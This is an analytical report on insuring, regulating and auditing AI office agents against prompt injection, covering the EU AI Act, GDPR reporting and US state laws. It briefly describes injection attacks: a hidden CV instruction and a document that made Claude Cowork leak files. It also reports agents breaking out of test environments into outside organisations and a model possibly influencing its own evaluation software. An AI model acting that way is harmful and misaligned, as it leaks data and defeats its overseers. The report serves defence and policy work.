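AIUC ties its insurance to a certification called AIUC-1. Auditors try to make an agent fail, leak data or act dangerously, and the insurance is priced according to how safe the agent is (Fortune, 2025). The standard addresses prompt injection and unauthorised actions. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the certificate's value will depend on its structure, governance and market acceptance.

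AIUC has a conflict of interest. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and prices the policies, earning commission on each sale, while a licensed insurer pays the claims. AIUC therefore gains from certifying more agents, although an insurer that kept losing money would presumably withdraw. Certifying a vendor's product also reveals little about how each customer uses it. A company that lets a certified invoice agent change bank details would face a very different risk from one that does not.

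### Can insurers act as regulators?

An insurer can influence a company's security before any loss occurs by refusing cover, requiring controls or charging careless customers more. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) argues that an insurer should ask what authority a company has given its AI rather than whether it uses AI.

At a 0.5% attack success rate, the invoice agent's expected loss was €480,000 a year without a cap and €6,000 with a €5,000 cap per hijack. If an insurer charged 30% more than the expected loss, the annual premiums would be €624,000 without the cap and €7,800 with it. The company would install the cap just to save on insurance, whereas a regulator would need a rule and an inspector to get the same result.

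The main difficulty is that insurers have little data for calculating such premiums. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any of the specialist AI products. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, which found that insurance cover bore little relation to what had gone wrong. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual decline in a model's accuracy, but the study recorded no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

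Zhu replies that cyber insurance also developed before insurers had much claims data, when they relied on scenarios and estimates of exposure. The precedent is fair, and caps make the lack of data less serious. At attack success rates from 0.1% to 8.5%, the capped agent's expected annual loss ranges from €1,200 to €102,000, whereas the uncapped agent's can exceed €8 million. An insurer that can't measure a model's resistance to prompt injection can therefore still insure the agent by capping the loss from a hijack, and it can check the caps directly.

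Caps help much less with losses that hit many customers at once. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies with capped agents, a rare bad year cost €100 million in total. If each company paid a premium of €7,800 a year, the insurer would collect €7.8 million a year. Even with no other costs, it would need 13 years of premiums to pay for one bad year. There is about an even chance that a bad year would come before it had collected that much. The insurer would therefore need a lot of capital, or reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

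Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses spread across many insurers' customers in this way. They consider solutions including a shared reinsurance pool, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and a government guarantee. The bonds would need an agreed trigger, but a measurable event such as an outage at a model developer may not match the losses companies suffer. A government guarantee could cover the largest losses, but there has been no disaster to create political support for one.

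Insurers can also exclude AI agents from coverage, which is easier than supervising them. An insurer that excludes every AI claim has no financial reason to check whether the invoice agent has a payment cap. Competition may keep some insurers in the market. Lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive and that some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead. But Leung and colleagues expect insurers to start limiting their total payout for failures at a single AI provider. A company could then meet all its insurer's security requirements and still be largely uninsured if one attack worked on everyone's agents.

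## What laws and standards require, and how compliance is checked

Most safeguards an office agent needs are still only recommended. In the EU, the invoice company must protect the personal data its agent handles and help its staff understand the technology. But neither the EU's AI Act nor the new American state laws on powerful models require it to limit the agent's tools, check the agent's payments or have a person approve changes to bank details.

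### Where an office agent stands under the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for models and systems both apply. These rules take effect in stages. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

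| Rules | Who has to follow them | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | Vendors and deployers | February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Vendors and deployers | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Mainly vendors | August 2026 |
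| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Vendors and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | Vendors and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Steptoe says the regulation did not suspend the bans or the model rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, so regulators will have to decide whether a new model is a significant change.

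Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing among the Act's high-risk uses. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list. The recruiter's software in David C's example, which read a hidden line in a CV, would normally be covered. According to Data Protection Report (2026), an organisation that builds its own agent to sift CVs becomes a "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market, and takes on heavier duties.

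A recruiter can't avoid these duties by having a person confirm each rejection. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 require human involvement for compliance, but it does not change how a system is classified. The guidelines are not binding, though Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow them. There is an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision.

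This test suits prompt injection poorly because it is based on what an agent is for, while the damage from a hijack depends on what the agent can reach. An assistant that takes meeting notes is not high-risk under the Act, even if it has access to every mailbox in the company. Meta's Rule of Two would restrict that assistant but might well allow a CV reader that can't send anything out.

### What the high-risk rules will require

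Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act therefore does not require a CV-screening agent to be impossible to hijack. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design, then control the remaining risks and inform deployers about them.

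It is unclear how much "technically feasible" requires. On a strict reading, a vendor might have to adopt a design such as CaMeL even if its agent then completed fewer tasks. But the same article also calls for an appropriate balance in implementing the measures, which the vendor could cite to argue against such a design. The vendor will also judge, at least at first, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

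In the EU AI Act, Article 15 comes closest to a rule on prompt injection. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists several attacks, including poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It does not name prompt injection, but a CV with a hidden instruction to a hiring system fits that description. It is less clear how much resistance is enough, because the article requires only an "appropriate" level and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

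Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare an attack success rate. As *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes, a model can behave as expected on ordinary test data and still fail when somebody has altered the input. A provider could therefore truthfully declare 95% accuracy for an agent that reads CVs, even if the agent follows every instruction hidden in them.

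Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the overseer can override the system, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias (activeMind.legal reproduces the wording). It doesn't require a person to approve each action. Under a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems should also, where appropriate, have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", which fairly describes a policy check. But recitals only help to interpret a law, so a provider would not break the Act just by leaving out the check.

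Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where they control them. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Six months is a short time for an agent with memory, because an instruction planted in that memory can remain unused for longer.

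A deployer that builds on someone else's agent also needs information from the vendor. The amended Act requires the vendor, as the original provider, to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor of general office agents can therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, and a customer who turns the agent into a high-risk system anyway will have to assess the injection risk without the vendor's help.

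### Reporting a hijack

In the earlier example, the hijacked invoice agent sent a customer's name, address and bank details to the attacker. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the invoice company is the "controller", because it decided why and how to use that data. It must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless harm to people is unlikely. The company must also tell the customer without undue delay if the risk to her is high, as it is with stolen bank details.

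An article in secureagentics, a newsletter on agent security, describes a chief executive who assumed that the model's developer would be responsible if an agent went wrong. The article calls this mostly mistaken under British data protection law, which for now requires the deployer to report a breach. It also cites a January 2026 report in which the UK's data protection regulator conceded that leaving governance to end users won't always work, and suggested that suppliers may eventually have to build in more controls.

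Other reporting duties fall on the companies that make agents and models.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller, usually the deployer | A breach of personal data | 72 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | Makers of software products | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | First warning within 24 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 in the gravest cases |
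| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident | 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, longer for most others |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | A safety incident | 72 hours |

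Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report if that is the only way to meet the deadline. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Under draft guidance described by Freshfields, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2026 as Article 73's starting date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, a limit Latham & Watkins also stresses, so it will have little effect before December 2027. Incident reports from developers of the most powerful models go further. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says these reports include any patterns connected to the incident, including data on near misses. Refused tool calls are near misses, but the invoice company has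 no similar duty to report them.

None of these laws clearly requires a report about the supplier's missing €38,200. The theft involved no high-risk system and, on its own, no personal data. The vendor might have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, but could argue that a weakness shared by every language model is not a vulnerability in its product. A bank would have to report a major incident under EU financial-sector rules. An ordinary company can absorb the loss without reporting it, which helps explain why nobody knows how often real attacks succeed.

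The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts only when the company becomes aware of it, and a company that keeps poor logs may never find out.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, must assess and reduce that risk. The dangers that concern the Commission include loss of control and cyber offence (Fortune, 2026).

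The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

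The companies may not have to answer for these incidents under the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who argues that the Act plainly doesn't cover testing and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service. In the same article, a Commission official says that the AI Office won't police tests as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

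Scannell is more persuasive on the meaning of "put into service", since nobody at OpenAI meant to supply anything to Hugging Face. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions and that Hugging Face's servers were real, although this limit seems to be meant for deliberate field trials. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had found no violation.

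The outcome has limited bearing on prompt injection. An agent that customers already use is on the market, so the exemption doesn't protect its maker after a hijack. The model rules are hard to apply to a single hijack because they address systemic risk, and one stolen payment falls far short of that. An attack that worked on every copy of a popular agent in the same week would be much more likely to qualify.

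### The United States

No general federal statute sets security rules for AI agents. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST, asked the public how to secure them. CAISI warned in its request that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits", as VentureBeat reported. NIST has also been developing security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, and in February it published a concept paper on how agents could identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. Private companies don't have to follow any of this, but a court may consider it when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

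The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The demand could lead to penalties if either company misled consumers, but it would not create a standard for deployers.

Three states have gone further, but only for developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

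The invoice company develops no models, so none of these laws applies to it. They would also require little from the model's developer on hijacked invoice agents. California's law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the earlier example, 1,000 companies running the same capped agent lost €100 million in total in a bad year, about a tenth of California's damage threshold.

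### Guidance and standards

The most detailed documents about agents are voluntary. IMDA's framework for Singapore, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make specific people accountable, apply technical controls, and give users the information they need to meet their own responsibilities. Unlike the AI Act, it is organised around an agent's tools, permissions and autonomy. The six cyber agencies' joint guidance, published in May, makes similar recommendations but warns more strongly against using agents for sensitive tasks.

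ETSI, a European standards body, announced EN 304 223, a baseline standard for AI security, in the same month as Singapore's framework. It is based on a British code of practice and covers an AI system from design to disposal. The provisions most relevant to agents are that a system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and that operators should log its actions. Because the standard uses mandatory wording such as "shall", an auditor can check whether a company meets it. Following it does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act.

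Financial regulators mostly apply their existing rules to agents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to manage their technology risks since January 2025, whether or not AI is involved. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, suggests in its 2026 oversight report that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and where to involve a person, but the report adds no new duties. China's amended Cybersecurity Law has included a general provision on AI safety since January 2026, but the provision does not list controls for deployers of agents.

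The table compares the main instruments. "Implied" means that a rule demands suitable security without naming the measure.

| Instrument | Task limits | Isolation | Action checks | Approval | Logs | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules (law, from December 2027) | Use must follow the instructions | Implied | Implied | Oversight, but not of each action | At least six months | Required |
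| GDPR (law) | Data only for stated purposes | Implied | Implied | Human review of some automated decisions | Implied | Required for personal data |
| State laws on powerful models (law) | None | None | None | None | None | Severe incidents only |
| IMDA's framework (guidance) | Recommended | Recommended | Partly | Recommended | Recommended | No deadline |
| ETSI's standard (voluntary) | Minimum permissions | Partly | Implied | Oversight | Required by the standard | No deadline |
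| Joint agency guidance | Low-risk tasks only | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | No deadline |

The binding rules are strongest on what happens after a loss and weakest on requiring the payment check that would prevent it. They also apply mainly to developers of the largest models, who have duties about catastrophes, and to providers of hiring or credit systems, who will have duties about fairness and safety. A vendor that sells an invoice agent with no payment check belongs to neither group. It has to answer to its customers under contract law, but no AI regulator has a clear reason to examine the product.

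### What a test result has to state

A company judging whether an agent is safe enough will usually start with the vendor's test results. A single attack success rate is of little use, because the same model can perform very differently in different products. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When it operated a desktop, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

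A useful test report includes the type of agent, the number of attempts the attacker had, and whether the safeguards were on. The buyer needs the figure with safeguards to estimate its own risk, if its contract includes them. It also needs the figure without safeguards to see how much protection would remain if an attacker got past them. The buyer should also ask whether the attacker could adapt and which model answers when the product redirects a request, since both made a large difference in Anthropic's later tests.

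Few developers published all of this at the time. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 contained benchmark scores but did not show how the rates changed over repeated attempts, while Google described Gemini 3 only as more resistant than its earlier models. A buyer could not have compared these models with each other or with Anthropic's. Anthropic had also dropped its measure of direct injection, which made its results harder to compare from year to year. Laws could require a common reporting format, but the AI Act's cybersecurity article does not.

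Article 9 does oblige high-risk providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Setting the threshold in advance stops a vendor from choosing whichever standard its agent happens to meet. Proving that the agent meets a strict one is another matter. If a test of *n* independent attempts produces no successful attack, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly

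3 / *n*.

To show that the invoice agent meets the rate of one in 24,000 calculated earlier, the vendor would have to run about 72,000 test attacks without one succeeding, and those attacks would have to be as good as the ones criminals will use. A regulation could easily set a threshold that nobody can verify.

### Testers, auditors and buyers

Developers design most of the tests and have an interest in good results. They may also rely on the model being tested to help with its own evaluation. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence such software, but saw no sign that this had happened. VentureBeat advises buyers to have independent testers attack an agent before deploying it.

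Independent testers help most when they attack the finished product. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, the security firm PromptArmor hid an injection in a document and got the agent to send out confidential files through Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox allowed. A test of the model alone would not have included that address. Testers also need scenarios that the developer has not seen, because developers can train their models on public benchmarks.

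An audit can examine things that attack tests miss. At the invoice company, an auditor could read the payment rule, confirm that the agent's account cannot change bank details, and send 20 test invoices with false account numbers. The invoices would show whether the check refuses the payment, whether the log records the refusal, and whether anyone responds. Even if all 20 went well, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The auditor should therefore put more weight on the rule, which treats every false account number the same way.

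The AI Act provides for two kinds of outside scrutiny. The AI Office directly supervises some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the model. For these, it may enter business premises, copy records, order access to the system and appoint independent auditors, and it can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses. Separately, accredited bodies certify some high-risk systems before sale. The amended Act lists codes for the technologies these bodies may be approved to assess, and it puts "Agentic AI" under a catch-all code for emerging technologies not covered elsewhere. But providers of most systems on the high-risk list, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance, so no accredited body has to check whether a hiring tool follows instructions hidden in a CV.

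Buyers can fill part of this gap through their contracts. EU banks must already obtain rights of access and audit from technology suppliers that support critical functions. A government department or a large retailer could demand the same from an agent vendor, along with test results in a fixed format and notice whenever the model changes. The invoice company has too little bargaining power to do this, but it would benefit if large buyers published their conditions and vendors found it cheaper to offer everyone the same version of the product.

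### Fixed rules and required results

Laws and standards can set fixed rules, which require specific measures such as keeping logs for six months, or outcome-based duties, which require a result such as an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Inspectors can check compliance with a fixed rule quickly, and a small company knows when it has done enough. Outcome-based duties still work when technology changes. A fixed rule written in 2023 might have required a filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and companies would still have to pay for one today even if it no longer helped.

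Outcome-based duties are hard to enforce when they require an appropriate level of resistance to prompt injection, because nobody can measure that resistance precisely. A vendor and a regulator could look at the same tests and disagree in good faith about whether the level was appropriate, and the company would find out which of them was right only after a loss. Duties about the agent's actions are easier to check. For example, "No email can change the account we pay" leaves the design open, but an inspector can test it in an afternoon. Such duties seem to combine most of the advantages of outcome-based and prescriptive rules, though somebody has to write them separately for payments, deletions and disclosures.

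### Compliance on paper

A company can produce documents for any of these duties without improving its security. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. According to the article, adequate proof would include a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the event that triggers a review, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The article also says that most mid-sized companies have a log retention policy, but many cannot show that it covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records.

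Rules on automation bias are especially easy to meet without reducing the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias and divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers. A vendor could meet the wording with a warning in the manual, and a deployer could have its clerks sign a form saying they had read it. In the experiments on approval, people who were shown clear requests still approved many bad ones, so there is little reason to expect a warning and a signed form to make much difference.

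An inspector can learn more from what the controls have done than from the written policy. If a clerk has approved all 2,000 requests in a year, including false ones the company planted as a test, the approval gate isn't working. A payment check that has never refused anything may have faced no attacks, or it may have been disconnected. Testing it with a single false invoice will show which.
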